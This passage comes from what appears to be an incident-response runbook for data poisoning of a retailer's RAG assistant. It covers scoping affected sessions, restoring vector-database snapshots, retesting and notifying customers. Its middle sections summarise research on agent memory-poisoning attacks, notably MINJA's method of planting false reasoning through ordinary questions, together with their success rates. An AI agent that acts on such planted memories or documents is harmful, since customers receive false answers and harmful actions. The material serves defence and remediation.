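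Poisoned texts are hardest to find when an attacker uses many accounts, different wording and several subjects, most of which nobody has reported. Comparing the knowledge base with a backup may then be the only search that covers everything. If the owners can't read all the changes in a reasonable time, restoring the backup and readmitting changes as people approve them is probably less work.

### When to stop

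No search can prove that every poisoned text is gone, and random sampling doesn't help much. If four more poisoned chunks remained among the 29,000 that changed, the team would have to read about 15,000 randomly chosen chunks to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

The team therefore needs a stopping rule that it agreed before the incident. A reasonable one for the retailer has four conditions:

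- The team has run all six outward searches from every confirmed text, and the latest round found nothing new.
- For every reported question, the ten highest-ranked chunks that remain (twice the number the assistant retrieves) contain no false text that supports the wrong answer.
- Someone who knows the subject has checked every edit by a suspect account and recorded it as genuine or false.
- The owners of the highest-risk pages have read every change since the attacker's earliest known access.

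The retailer could meet the first three by 18:00. The first round uses one page to find the other two, and the second round, starting from those two, finds nothing new. Reading the high-risk pages may take another day, but the returns collection can come back before then if its owner has finished with it.

If a search keeps finding new texts, the team should widen the time window or the list of suspect accounts instead of stopping at the deadline. The list due at 18:00 is a *first* list, and the commander can issue it with unfinished searches marked. The final version should state which accounts, dates and sources the team searched and which it left out, so that if another wrong answer turns up in April, the engineer knows what hasn't been searched.

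## Finding which sessions were affected

The list of poisoned chunks lets the retailer clean the knowledge base, but it doesn't show which customers received a false answer. The AI engineer must give the incident commander a first count of affected sessions by 22:00 on 10 March and a full list by 14:00 the next day. About 92,000 sessions took place during the exposure window, most of them unrelated to returns.

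### Five grades of effect

"Affected" can mean that a search returned false text that the model never received, or that a customer spent money because of it. The company has to treat the customers in these two cases differently, so the runbook should grade each session by the furthest effect that the records support.

| Grade | What happened in the session | Decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
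| 1. Active | It took place while a poisoned text was retrievable | Which logs to put on legal hold, and what upper limit to give management |
| 2. Retrieved | A search returned a poisoned text | Which subjects to keep switched off, since the questions show where the text comes up |
| 3. Prompted | A poisoned text entered the model's prompt | Which answers and saved memories someone must read |
| 4. Misinformed | The answer carried the false claim | Whom to correct |
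| 5. Acted | A customer, employee or agent acted on it | What to reverse or pay back |

A session usually passes through the grades in order, but it can skip some. A cached answer can misinform a customer without any retrieval in that session, and an agent can issue a refund because of a poisoned text without repeating the false claim in its reply.

### The blast-radius query

The engineer starts with a table called `poisoned`, which has one row per poisoned text. Each row records the content hash, when the text became retrievable and when the team quarantined it. The engineer then uses a query to find each hash in the retrieval log and trace the matching sessions through the prompt record, the answers and the actions.

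```sql
WITH hits AS (
  SELECT r.session, r.hash, r.time
  FROM   retrieval_log r
  JOIN   poisoned p ON r.hash = p.hash
  WHERE  r.time >= p.live_from        -- each text's own window
    AND  r.time <  p.live_until
)
SELECT s.session,
       MAX(CASE
             WHEN act.session IS NOT NULL THEN 5   -- acted
             WHEN ans.session IS NOT NULL THEN 4   -- misinformed
             WHEN pr.session  IS NOT NULL THEN 3   -- prompted
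             WHEN h.session   IS NOT NULL THEN 2   -- retrieved
             ELSE 1                                -- active
           END) AS grade
FROM      sessions      s
LEFT JOIN hits          h   ON h.session = s.session
LEFT JOIN prompt_record pr  ON pr.session = h.session
                           AND pr.hash = h.hash
LEFT JOIN answers       ans ON ans.session = pr.session
                           AND ans.time >= h.time
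                           AND ans.false_claim
LEFT JOIN actions       act ON act.session = ans.session
                           AND act.time > ans.time
WHERE     s.end_time   >= window_start
  AND     s.start_time <  window_end
GROUP BY  s.session;
```

The false answer can be any answer after the retrieval, not just the next one. Chat assistants usually resend the earlier conversation to the model with each new question, so a customer who asked about returns at the start may get the false claim again ten minutes later.

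Limiting the search for each hash to its text's own window matters if the attacker brings back an old page, because identical wording has the same hash. Suppose the retailer really did offer free returns last December and the attacker restored that version in March. Its hash would match correct answers from December as well as false ones from March. The engineer should also run the search once without the time limits, because they would hide any match after the quarantine, and such a match means that the block has failed somewhere.

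Filling in the `false_claim` column requires judgement. A search for "free returns" misses "you won't pay anything to send it back" and catches "we don't offer free returns". A language model can sort the answers first, but people should check a random sample of its verdicts, as Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) did with the model that judged their tests of agent memory in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. The retailer has few enough answers to skip the model. Only the 1,380 prompted sessions need a verdict, and two people could split them and finish in under four hours at 20 seconds each.

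The `actions` table combines the assistant's tool calls with the retailer's records of returns, refunds and orders. The query should join `actions` directly to the prompt record for actions the assistant took by itself, because the answer may not mention the claim.

Of the 92,000 active sessions, 1,840 retrieved at least one poisoned chunk, and in 1,380 of those a poisoned chunk entered the prompt. In the other 460, the poisoned chunks were left out because somebody had begun trimming the lowest-ranked chunks from long prompts in late February. The answer repeated the false claim in 920 sessions, two-thirds of those with a poisoned chunk in the prompt. The rerun test had a higher rate, 95%, because it used a question for which four of the five chunks made the claim. Other customers had asked how long a refund takes, or their prompts contained one false chunk and several true ones.

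### Checking that the list is complete

The query can find only sessions that the logs link to a poisoned chunk. If the results don't include the session of the customer who complained, something is wrong with the query or the records. Finding that session is only weak evidence that the query found the other affected sessions.

The team could read some of the sessions that the query did not flag. There are 90,160 with no logged retrieval of a poisoned chunk. Suppose someone reads 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds no false claim. If a share p of the unflagged sessions did carry the claim, the chance of such a clean sample would be about

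(1 − p)^300

This falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly 1%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the unflagged sessions were affected. But 1% of 90,160 is about 900 sessions, almost as many as the query found.

At the retailer, the query had missed 310 sessions in which the false claim came from the answer cache, without a logged search. The chance that a random sample of 300 contains none of the 310 is

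(1 − 310/90,160)^300 ≈ 0.36

The team's sample of 300 sessions had more than a one-in-three chance of including no cached sessions, and the team would then have closed the list. A sample of about 870 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. To rule out a group as small as ten, the team would have to read about 23,000 sessions.

Sampling is too blunt for this, so the team must search the cache directly:

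```sql
SELECT c.session
FROM   cache_record c
JOIN   answers a ON a.answer_id = c.original_answer
WHERE  a.false_claim;
```

The search for affected sessions should extend past the time of the quarantine, because a cached answer can reach customers until someone bypasses the cache or the entry expires. If the system keeps no record of cache use, the engineer can search the chat transcripts for the exact wording of each false answer. This works better for cached answers than for newly written ones, because a simple cache repeats an answer word for word.

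Including the 310 cached sessions raises the number of misinformed sessions from 920 to 1,230. If the company had instead written to the customers in every session where a search returned a poisoned chunk, it would have contacted customers from another 920 sessions who never received the claim and missed everyone in the 310 sessions where it came from the cache.

Customer service then compares the 1,230 sessions with the order records and finds that the customer acted on the claim in 230 of them, mostly by sending something back. Some of these customers would have returned their goods anyway, but that hardly matters, since the assistant had told all of them that returns were free. The number can still grow, because a customer who got the answer on 9 March may not post the parcel until April. The comparison can also miss a customer who bought a second coat because returns were free, since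 the records show only an ordinary purchase.

Two further checks cost less than a large random sample:

- Apart from greetings and fixed replies, every answer should match an entry in either the retrieval log or the cache record. The window contains about 368,000 answers, and a query can list the ones with neither entry. A cluster of them from one server probably means that its logging failed.
- The team can sample where false claims are likely. Suppose about 3,700 of the unflagged sessions mention returns or refunds, and all 310 cached sessions are among them. Reading 35 of these at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

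If either check turns up a false claim, the engineer should find out how it got there and search for every other session that could have received it the same way. Extrapolating from the sample would estimate how many sessions were affected but wouldn't identify the customers.

### Replaying old questions when logs are missing

A company that records only questions and answers can't trace which data a RAG system consulted, as the Japanese AI Safety Institute points out. It can still search the saved answers for the false claim. If it kept only the questions, it has to replay them against a copy of the poisoned index:

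1. Load the copy in a test environment, with the embedding model and search settings that were in use at the time.
2. Run the search for each stored question from the exposure window, together with the conversation before it. A follow-up such as "and for shoes?" is useless alone.
3. Record whether a poisoned chunk appears in the top five.
4. Where one does, generate the answer 20 times and count how often it makes the false claim.

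The retailer can rerun old queries against the copy of the index it made in the first hour. This avoids most of the difficulty caused by later changes to the index, but other errors remain.

| Source of error | Effect on the replay | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The embedding model has changed | Different chunks reach the top five | The old model, or a new index of the same texts and a wider margin |
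| The index changed during the window | A copy from 10 March lacks chunks that competed for a place on 2 March | Older snapshots |
| The search is approximate | Fast indexes sometimes skip a close match, so two runs may return different chunks | An exact search, with a second look at poisoned chunks ranked sixth to tenth |
| Generation is random | The new answer may differ from the one the customer read | Repeated runs, which give a probability |
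| Nobody kept the question | The session drops out of the count | A separate figure for sessions that the team can't assess |

The Coalition for Secure AI says preserving the model's raw output is essential because generation is random. If the company has both the answers and the questions, it should read the answers and use replay only to decide which to read first.

If some logs survive, the engineer can use them to measure how accurate the replay is. With seven days of logs, the retailer would lack records for the first 53 hours, or about 22,000 sessions. It could also replay the other 70,000 sessions and compare the results with the log. If the replay found 90% of the affected sessions in the log and almost no unaffected ones, then 400 matches in the missing hours would suggest that about 440 sessions were affected in that period.

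Adding up the probabilities from the repeated runs gives a reasonable estimate of how many customers received the claim, but not which ones. A customer whose question produces the claim in 14 of 20 runs may still have received a correct answer. It is safer to assume the customer was misinformed in every session that retrieves a poisoned chunk on replay. Most of the mistakes will then be unnecessary corrections, which do much less harm than leaving a customer with the false answer.

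### Memories that outlast the incident

An assistant that saves notes about its users can carry a false claim from one session into the next. Suppose that on 5 March the retailer's assistant told a customer that returns were free, and saved a note that she prefers to order two sizes and send one back for free. On 20 March, ten days after the quarantine, it reads the note and repeats the claim. The exposure window is still open for that customer, even though searches of the knowledge base no longer return poisoned chunks.

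*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user can plant a harmful memory just by asking questions. The attack, MINJA, works on agents that keep one memory bank for all users. After a task, the agent saves the question and its reasoning. When a new question arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar records as examples to follow.

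In one medical example, the attacker wants any question about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks a normal question about A and appends a claim that A's data is now under B. The agent follows this claim in its reasoning and saves the result. The attacker then repeats the question, each time with a little less of the appended text. Because the agent retrieves its own earlier records as examples, it keeps making the switch. Eventually the memory bank contains an ordinary question about patient A with false reasoning attached, and when another user asks something similar, the agent copies that reasoning.

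The team tested MINJA on agents for medical records, online shopping and general questions, with 10 or 15 attack questions per target. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions planted a malicious record, and 76.8% of later questions about the target led the agent to follow the attacker's reasoning. The latter rate ranged from 57% on one set of hospital records to 99% for a shopping agent that used GPT-4o. The models tested, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are now old. An assistant that keeps each customer's memories separate would also limit the damage to one account, unless the attacker hijacked others.

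The victim of a MINJA attack has typed nothing suspicious, and there may be no poisoned document to find. The attacker's early questions, with the appended claim in full, may still be in the memory bank, so an engineer who finds one suspicious record should read everything else from the same account. The coalition's playbook describes MINJA as *indirect* prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. But MINJA's attacker types the text into the chat, so a team that relied on this description could waste hours searching documents.

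Automatic screening did not reliably separate malicious questions from harmless ones. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag malicious questions. A prompt written for the medical attack caught 131 of 135 on one set of hospital records but none of 135 on the shopping agent. A general prompt caught more across the different agents but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions about those hospital records.

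### How often a stored memory takes effect

Documents can also plant false memories in an assistant. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid text in articles, code and other files to make an assistant save a false fact about its user. They measured separately how often the assistant saved, retrieved and used the false memories, much as the five grades separate retrieval from misinformation. When the model managed its own memory, the attack planted false preferences and beliefs at rates ranging from 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% for GPT-5.5. The team also tried a selection of these successful attacks on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 of 25 worked on each.

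A planted memory resurfaced mainly when the user raised a related subject. A separate memory manager retrieved it for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. The engineer should therefore start with later sessions about returns and refunds, but still search the whole memory store, because a memory unused for a month can take effect when its subject comes up.

In related agent tasks, a retrieved memory changed the agent's actions 60% to 89% of the time. That range excludes attempts in which the assistant never saved or retrieved the memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns against treating such a conditional rate as the success rate of the whole attack, which was 3% to 66% in these tasks. The same mistake is easy to make at the retailer, where the false claim appeared in two-thirds of prompted sessions but just over 1% of active sessions.

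An agent's design greatly affects how often it stores poisoned content and how often that content influences later sessions. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases, using the same model in two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES. OpenClaw stored the attacker's content in 34% of cases and HERMES in 67%. Stored content influenced a later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in HERMES. When the attack used plain false statements presented as policy, as the retailer's attacker did, OpenClaw stored them in 8% of attempts and HERMES in 65%.

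How an agent loads its memory affects how a team counts sessions. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool, which a log can record. HERMES copies its saved memory into the standing instructions at the start of every session, without a search. A retrieval log would not show this, yet every session that began with the poisoned memory is a prompted session. To find these sessions, the engineer needs to know when the memory changed and which sessions started afterwards.

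*MemoryDojo* followed a single poisoned tool result through sequences of up to 60 sessions and found that the poison spread to new or rewritten memories in all five systems tested. With the unoptimised attack, 18% to 40% of the later tasks that retrieved poison retrieved at least one of these copies. Up to 8% retrieved only copies, so searching for the original memory alone would miss those sessions. Optimising the attack raised that share to as much as 17.5% in one system.

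In four of the five systems, the agent carried out the attacker's instruction in about a quarter of the tasks that retrieved it. In the fifth, it did so in about one in seven. When the memory was already full of harmless material from about 50 earlier conversations, the agent carried out the instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in one system it never did. But a low rate per task can affect many users over time. In the system with the 5.3% rate, 45% of the test runs included at least one successful attack.

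MINJA had a similar but less consistent weakness. On one set of hospital records, its success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of harmless questions rose from 25 to 100, but it stayed above 80% on the other two datasets in that test. Having many harmless entries in a memory store may make poisoned ones less effective, but a response team can't rely on that.

### Following the copies

The engineer should start at the prompted sessions and look for everything the assistant wrote or did there that outlasted the conversation.

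| Where copies go | What to search |
|---|---|
| Agent memory | Memories with a poisoned chunk's hash among their sources, then all memories from prompted sessions |
| Tool calls | Refunds, changed orders and notes in customer records, with the arguments of each call |
| Exported reports | Files, emails and tickets that the assistant wrote, with their recipients |
| Re-ingested summaries | Indexed texts that the assistant wrote itself |

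A hash search will miss memories that the system reworded when saving them, a possibility that *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) also notes. If the system didn't record which chunks each memory came from, the engineer has to search the memories by meaning, using the false claim as the query, and have the document owner read the closest matches.

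Summaries that are added back to the index are the most troublesome copies, because they become sources for new answers. Suppose the retailer's assistant summarises every resolved chat and the ingestion process indexes them as help articles. A chat on 3 March produces an article that says returns are free, and the assistant can retrieve it from 4 March. The article has its own hash and would stay live after the team quarantined the original four chunks. Some of the chats in which the assistant retrieved it would then produce more articles.

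The search therefore has to repeat:

1. List every poisoned chunk, false answer and false memory found so far.
2. Find everything that the system wrote from each one, and keep the items that carry the claim.
3. Add any item that a later session could retrieve to the `poisoned` table, with its own start and end time, and run the blast-radius query again. If the system loads an item without a search, add every session that started with it.
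4. Check the cache and the places in the table above for each newly affected session.
5. Repeat until a full pass finds no new item.

Ingestion and memory writes must stay frozen throughout, or the assistant can create new copies while the engineer traces old ones. The count of misinformed customers can change with each pass, so the first list should include the time and number of the pass that produced it.

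Emails and exported files are harder to trace. If the assistant put the false policy in a weekly report and a manager forwarded it to a delivery company, the retailer's logs may not record anything after that email. The engineer should record the last known recipient, and someone will have to ask that person where the report went next.

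## Restoring the knowledge base and proving it clean

By 18:00 on 10 March, the retailer has quarantined the four poisoned chunks, and the AI engineer's searches have found no others. The returns collection is still switched off, so customers who ask about returns get a fixed reply that refers them to staff. The incident commander has until 22:00 to choose which earlier state of the knowledge base to restore and to list what the company would lose by restoring it.

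### Four ways back

The latest clean snapshot is from 02:00 on 1 March, seven hours before the attacker's edits. Staff have made 1,150 legitimate document changes since then, 40 of them in the returns collection. The estimates below assume that reviewing a change takes two minutes and that the system embeds 100 chunks a second.

| Option | Time needed | Legitimate changes lost | Poison that may remain |
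|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the known texts and bring back the earlier versions of those pages | Minutes | None | Any text the team hasn't found |
| Revert one source or collection | About an hour and a half | 40, until someone reviews them | Unfound text in other collections |
| Restore the whole snapshot | About 10 minutes, then 38 person-hours of review | 1,150, until someone reviews them | Text planted before the snapshot, and false changes that a reviewer approves |
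| Rebuild from verified originals | 53 minutes, plus the time to verify the originals | Every document without a verified original | False statements that the verification missed |

Pinecone's *Backups overview* gives the 10-minute figure for fewer than a million embeddings in one partition of an index, and up to five hours for 100 million. Five people would need just under 8 hours to review 1,150 changes, whereas the system could re-embed all 320,000 chunks in 53 minutes. Faster hardware would hardly help, because the company has a limited number of people who know whether a change is correct.

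Two minutes per change is realistic only if reviewers compare the old and new versions of each document instead of reading the 29,000 altered chunks. So many chunks changed because one insertion near the top of a long page can shift the start of every chunk after it.

How much work a rebuild takes depends on what "verified" means. If someone has to read all 40,000 documents, five people would need about 33 working days. If the company accepts the versions that its wiki held on 1 March, reviewers need to check the same 1,150 changes as with the snapshot. In that case, the rebuild's one advantage over the snapshot is that it creates every chunk afresh and so drops anything an attacker wrote straight into the index.

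### Correcting the originals first

The team has to correct the three wiki pages before it restores anything, or the next synchronisation will index the false text again. Correcting them is not quite enough, because the ingestion process also stores its own state.

Many ingestion processes save a marker, such as the time of the last change they processed, so they don't have to reread every document each hour. Restoring the index doesn't move this marker. At the retailer it would still point to 10 March, so the process would skip everything from the previous nine days, and the restored index would stay out of date without any error message. If an engineer sets the marker back to 1 March, the next run loads all 1,150 changes at once, including any that nobody has reviewed. It is safer to leave the marker at the moment ingestion froze and load the approved changes from a list.

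Restoring a snapshot also brings back documents deleted after it was taken. These could include the sales page of a recalled product, or personal data that a customer asked the company to erase. The ingestion record shows when each document was removed from the index, so the team can delete these documents again before putting the restored index back into use.

### Deleted text that is still on the disk

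Many databases delete an entry by marking it as deleted. Searches then skip the entry, and a background process called compaction removes it later. According to the documentation of LynseDB, a small database project, an operator can restore a deleted item only until compaction runs. Weaviate's *Backups* describes a similar process that merges small files into larger ones and drops redundant data. The database pauses this process while it copies a backup.

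To confirm a deletion, the engineer should use the exact count or look up the four chunks by their identifiers. The totals that Qdrant displays are approximate and unreliable because, according to Qdrant's *Collections*, the database may keep changed or deleted entries for a while and may temporarily duplicate others.

Customers can't receive a chunk that searches skip, so the delay does no harm by itself, but it does affect backups. Zilliz, which sells a hosted service based on the Milvus database, explains in *Manage Snapshots (SDK)* that a restore copies the data files and deletion logs without rewriting the data. A snapshot made after the quarantine could therefore still contain the poisoned chunks, with only a log entry keeping them out of the results. If the team instead loads the approved texts into a new, empty index, the poisoned chunks never enter it.

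### How far to take each store back

Restoring everything to 02:00 on 1 March sounds tidy, but that moment is wrong for some of the stores.

| Store | State to restore | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | The approved version of each page | Ingestion indexes the false text again |
| Index | Chunks of those same versions | The assistant quotes wording that the page no longer contains |
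| Metadata, such as access rules and dates | Values that match those versions | A search filter hides the right page or shows it to the wrong people |
| Answer cache | Empty | Customers keep getting old answers |
| Agent memory | Today's memory, without anything derived from the poison | Customers lose nine days of genuine preferences |

The embeddings also have to come from the embedding model the assistant uses now. Suppose the retailer had changed its embedding model on 5 March, four days after the snapshot. If the two models produce embeddings of different lengths, the search fails and someone notices. If the lengths are the same, the search runs without an error but returns chunks that have little to do with the question.

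According to Pinecone's *Restore an index*, a restored index keeps its old vector dimension and similarity measure, and its old embedding model if Pinecone does the embedding. The retailer would have to run the old model temporarily or take 53 minutes to re-embed the snapshot's texts. Since version 1.18, Qdrant has let operators add a second set of embeddings to a collection and fill it in the background, but searches on the new set return nothing until it has entries.

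### What current databases restore

Most backup features are designed for hardware failure and accidental deletion. After a disk failure, a company wants its newest copy and any surviving live data. Default settings can hinder recovery from a poisoning, because the newest copy probably contains the poison and the live data is suspect.

Qdrant's *Snapshots* describes the default setting, `replica`, which gives priority to existing data when a snapshot conflicts with it. An engineer who restored the clean snapshot over the live collection without changing this setting to `snapshot` could see the restore succeed and still have all four poisoned chunks. Weaviate avoids this problem by refusing to restore a collection that already exists, but someone in a hurry might then delete the live collection to make room and lose the evidence.

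Pinecone restores into a new index, and Zilliz's *Snapshots* describes a restore into a new collection. With either service, the team can inspect the result before customers see it. AWS automatically takes hourly snapshots of OpenSearch Serverless but can restore them only to the original collection.

| Service | What one copy contains | Where it can go | What else to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qdrant snapshot | One collection on one machine | A new or existing collection, on the same minor version or the next | A cluster needs one per machine, and aliases need separate recovery |
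| Weaviate backup | The whole database or chosen collections | A database without those collections, with the same number and names of machines | Users and roles stay behind unless the operator asks for them |
| Pinecone backup | One serverless index | A new index in the same project | Entries from the last 15 minutes may be missing |
| Zilliz snapshot | One collection, mostly as references to existing files | A new collection in the same cluster | Recent data may be missing unless the operator first writes it to storage, and Zilliz says snapshots don't replace backups |
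| AWS OpenSearch Serverless snapshot | Indexes with their data and settings | The original collection only | The operator can restore selected indexes |

None of these features can restore a single document to an earlier version. The smallest unit they can restore is a collection or an index, and Weaviate can't restore one tenant (one customer's section of a shared collection) separately. A company can therefore revert one source directly only if it has kept that source in its own collection or index, as the retailer has done with its returns documents. If the retailer had put all 40,000 documents in one index, the engineer would have to restore the snapshot to a temporary index and copy the returns documents out.

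### Keeping a snapshot that is old enough

If the retailer kept only seven nightly snapshots, the oldest on 10 March would be from 4 March, and every one would contain the poison. Keeping too few snapshots is an easy mistake to make. Pinecone requires an expiry date for scheduled backups, and the example in its documentation is a daily backup that expires after seven days.

Ten snapshots would have been just enough to include a clean copy at the time of the quarantine, but that copy would have expired 11 hours later, at 02:00 on 11 March. The incident commander's hold on routine deletion therefore has to cover snapshots as well as logs.

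Since nobody knows how long a poisoning usually goes unnoticed, it makes sense to keep some much older copies. Thirty nightly and twelve monthly snapshots would take up about 110 GB at the retailer, at roughly 2.6 GB each, which costs a few dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices. The details of each product can still upset the plan:

- Pinecone allows one active schedule per index, so the company would have to create the monthly copies in some other way.
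- Weaviate can save only the changes since an earlier backup. Deleting that earlier backup breaks every later one that depends on it, so a rule that simply removes the oldest copy could ruin the rest.
- Zilliz keeps old data files for as long as a snapshot refers to them, and warns that in extreme cases a single snapshot can double the storage bill.

The copies also need protection from the attacker. Pinecone keeps backups in the same project as the index, so someone with control of the project might be able to delete both. Alibaba Cloud states that its users can't restore a deleted snapshot. Weaviate can write backups to storage that doesn't allow changes or deletions if the operator first turns off a check that tries to delete a test file.

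Without a clean snapshot, the retailer could still rebuild from the wiki's page history. Support tickets and crawled web pages may have no such history, so the retailer would need to have stored every text under its content hash to restore them.

### What the retailer should do

The retailer should revert the returns collection and leave the others as they are. Reverting it takes 80 minutes of the head of returns policy's time and removes any false text that the searches missed in the collection the attacker chose to target. Deleting the four chunks and restoring three old pages would be quicker and might well be enough, but it would leave any such text in place. Restoring the whole snapshot would take another 37 person-hours, and the team has found no sign of poison in the other collections.

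This choice relies on the retailer's records. The edits came from one account, the wiki's history looks intact, and all six outward searches agree. The commander should restore the whole snapshot if the owners of the high-risk pages find even one planted statement outside returns, if new poisoned texts keep appearing, or if a false statement could injure someone.

If the attacker could write to the database itself, as CodeWall's agent could at McKinsey, the edit history no longer shows what is in the index, so a rebuild is the better choice.

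Restoring the whole snapshot is also a better option when the poisoning is discovered early. The retailer's staff make about five document changes an hour, so if the complaint had arrived within a day, restoring the snapshot would have undone about 120 changes. One person could review those in four hours, which is worth doing to avoid relying on the searches.

A runbook should therefore list the questions responders must answer to choose between the options, rather than fix the choice in advance. The AI Safety Institute warns that fixed countermeasures can cause excessive downtime in AI systems. A rule such as "always restore last night's snapshot" would also have restored the poisoned content.

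### Readmitting the good changes

The quarantined live index stays in use for questions on other subjects during the review, so reviewers don't need to rush. If a document changed several times, they can save time by checking only the latest version. Someone other than the editor should approve each change, and changes made by a suspect account also need confirmation from the account's real owner.

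In a larger restore, the team can use the retrieval log to decide which changes to review first. A few popular pages probably account for most of what customers read, so the team should start with changes to those. If the old version of a page would do harm, such as by giving an outdated price or safety warning, the team should keep the page out of the index until someone has approved the new version.

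### Tests before reopening

The engineer builds the restored collection beside the live one, under a different name. The assistant finds its collection through an alias, a second name that an operator can point at either collection. Weaviate's *Collection aliases* describes this method for planned changes. The operator fills the new collection while the old one serves users, switches the alias instantly, and deletes the old collection only after verification. Zilliz's *Manage Aliases* describes the same kind of switch, which requires no changes to the application.

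The quickest test compares the hashes in the new collection with the list of approved texts. It needs no test questions or judgement, and it finds every missing or unexpected chunk. It can't show whether a search still finds the right text.

To check that the restored knowledge base is clean, the team replays the 1,840 questions that had retrieved poison, one from each session already identified, along with the conversation before each question. None of the results should contain the false claim in any wording. The searches will return 9,200 chunks, but the same few pages will come up repeatedly, so the head of returns policy might have only a couple of hundred different chunks to read. The engineer then generates answers and checks them for the claim, since an old cached answer or a changed prompt could still produce it.

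The engineer should first run the same questions against the saved copy of the poisoned index, where nearly all of them should retrieve a poisoned chunk. If only half do, the replay doesn't reproduce the original searches, and a clean result on the new collection is weak evidence that the poison is gone.

A separate set of 500 ordinary questions, on topics such as parcels, prices and warranties, shows whether the restore has lost anything. Each question needs a known answer and a known source page. Some should concern pages that changed after 1 March, because a restore is most likely to leave those pages out of date. Whoever writes the expected answers should get them from the responsible department, because an answer copied from a poisoned page would make the false text pass.

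The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends trying to reproduce the attack. At the retailer, this means checking that the hijacked account's old sessions and access tokens no longer work, and that an unapproved edit to a returns page no longer reaches the index.

### Removing the copies

The search for affected sessions produced a list of cached answers, memories and documents derived from the poison. The team empties the whole cache, which only slows responses somewhat. It can't erase every memory, so it deletes the listed ones individually. Editing them instead is risky. For example, removing "for free" from the note about the customer who orders two sizes leaves a preference that she may hold only because of the false answer.

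The team has to delete help articles and reports at their source as well as in the index, for the same reason that it corrected the wiki first. It should also check test systems and any past answers that developers use to evaluate or train models.

The nightly snapshots from 2 to 10 March also contain the poison. The company may need them as evidence, so it should keep them in restricted storage, clearly labeled as poisoned, until the hold ends. Otherwise an engineer who doesn't know about the incident could restore one after a disk failure in April.

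### Poison that the tests can't reach

If the assistant passes on all 1,840 replayed questions, the team can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than about one in 600 similar questions. But the replayed questions all retrieved the known poison, which concerned returns, so they provide no evidence about whether the warranty page contains a false statement.

The ordinary questions also cover other subjects, but thinly. Suppose a poisoned text affects one query in 10,000, or about four a day at the retailer. A random set of 500 questions would have a 95% chance of missing it. The team would need about 30,000 questions for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once, and someone would still have to recognise the answer as false. Even that many questions would miss a text that affects answers only when the query contains a secret trigger phrase.

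For subjects outside returns, the team therefore has to rely mainly on the searches by account, source and date, and on the owners' review of changes. Extra test questions would add little. The head of returns policy should sign that the returns content is correct, and the incident commander should sign that the team has completed the listed searches and tests. Neither should sign a statement that the whole knowledge base is clean.

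### Switching over

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a phased return to service, with leadership approval at key stages and closer monitoring throughout. Teams commonly start by sending a small share of users to the new version. At the retailer, 10% of traffic for two hours would be about 83 sessions, with only five about returns. That might reveal a crash, but it would provide almost no evidence about false answers. The retailer can instead switch the returns collection for everyone and have staff read every answer about returns for the first day, covering about 600 sessions.

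The query-time block stays on after the switch. It adds almost no overhead, and any match with a poisoned hash should now raise an alarm. After the first day, the engineer checks the logs daily for 30 days, long enough to include monthly reports and other jobs that rarely run. The checks cover the poisoned hashes, new text that resembles the false passage, answers that promise free returns, and edits to the returns pages. A rise in "I don't know" replies would suggest that the restore lost a page.

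If a check finds the false claim, the engineer turns the returns collection off again and restores the fixed reply. Pointing the alias at the old collection would be a mistake because it still holds anything the searches missed.

Ingestion restarts last, one source at a time. The first run should contain only pages edited during the freeze, and the engineer should read the list of those pages before the run goes live.

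## Whom to tell, when and what to say

The restored knowledge base gives the correct returns policy, but 1,230 customers still have the false one, and 230 of them have acted on it. Legal counsel must make a first decision on whom to tell by 14:00 on 11 March, 24 hours after the complaint. The main reporting laws probably don't apply to a false returns policy, so the company must decide for itself what it owes these customers and how much it should know before writing to them.

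### Six audiences

The table lists the audiences roughly in the order they need to be told, although a legal deadline can mean regulators must be told first.

| Audience | What triggers contact | What the company must know first | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responders and executives | A credible report | The wrong answer and the page behind it | Incident commander |
| Staff who use the assistant or take calls | Containment | The true policy, and what to tell callers | Head of customer service |
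| Affected users | A false answer that someone could act on | Who received it, the correct information and the remedy | Legal counsel |
| Business customers and suppliers | The incident involves their systems, logs or customers, or a contract requires notice | What reached them and what they need to do | Legal counsel |
| Regulators | The facts meet a legal test, or may do so | The basic facts, since details can usually follow | Legal counsel |
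| The security community | Evidence that could help others find the same attacker | That the evidence is accurate and contains no customer data | Incident commander, after legal review |

The first message to executives should separate what the team knows from what it doesn't. At 15:00 on 10 March, the team knows that three pages were false and that it has blocked them, but not how many customers received the claim. An executive who hears only "up to 92,000 sessions" may repeat that to a journalist as the number of victims.

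Staff need to hear about the incident before customers do, because customers will phone them about the notice. Support agents may also have used the assistant and repeated its answer over the phone. The session logs don't cover those calls, so the head of customer service should ask the agents whether this happened.

A delivery company that received the false policy in a report needs a correction. The platform supplier needs to know if the attacker could have reached its other customers. Some contracts set a shorter deadline for giving notice than any law does.

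*AI incident response plans*, guidance from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, recommends deciding in advance who sends each notice, who receives it and at what stage. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends pre-approved templates. During an incident, getting a notice approved probably takes longer than writing it, so counsel should approve the notices beforehand, with blanks for the dates and the false claim.

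### Early with an uncertain list, or late with a firm one

Suppose that at 22:00 on 10 March the AI engineer has only the list of 1,840 sessions that retrieved poisoned text. If the company writes to all the customers in those sessions that night, 920 of the notices will be unnecessary, and the customers who received cached answers will be missed. If the company waits 16 hours, it will have the firm list of 1,230.

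Waiting gives more customers time to act on the false answer. Writing early is worthwhile if

r × t × h > n × c

Here r is the number of customers per hour who act on the claim, t is the number of hours until the list is firm, h is the harm each time a customer acts on the claim, n is the number of needless notices, and c is the cost of each needless notice.

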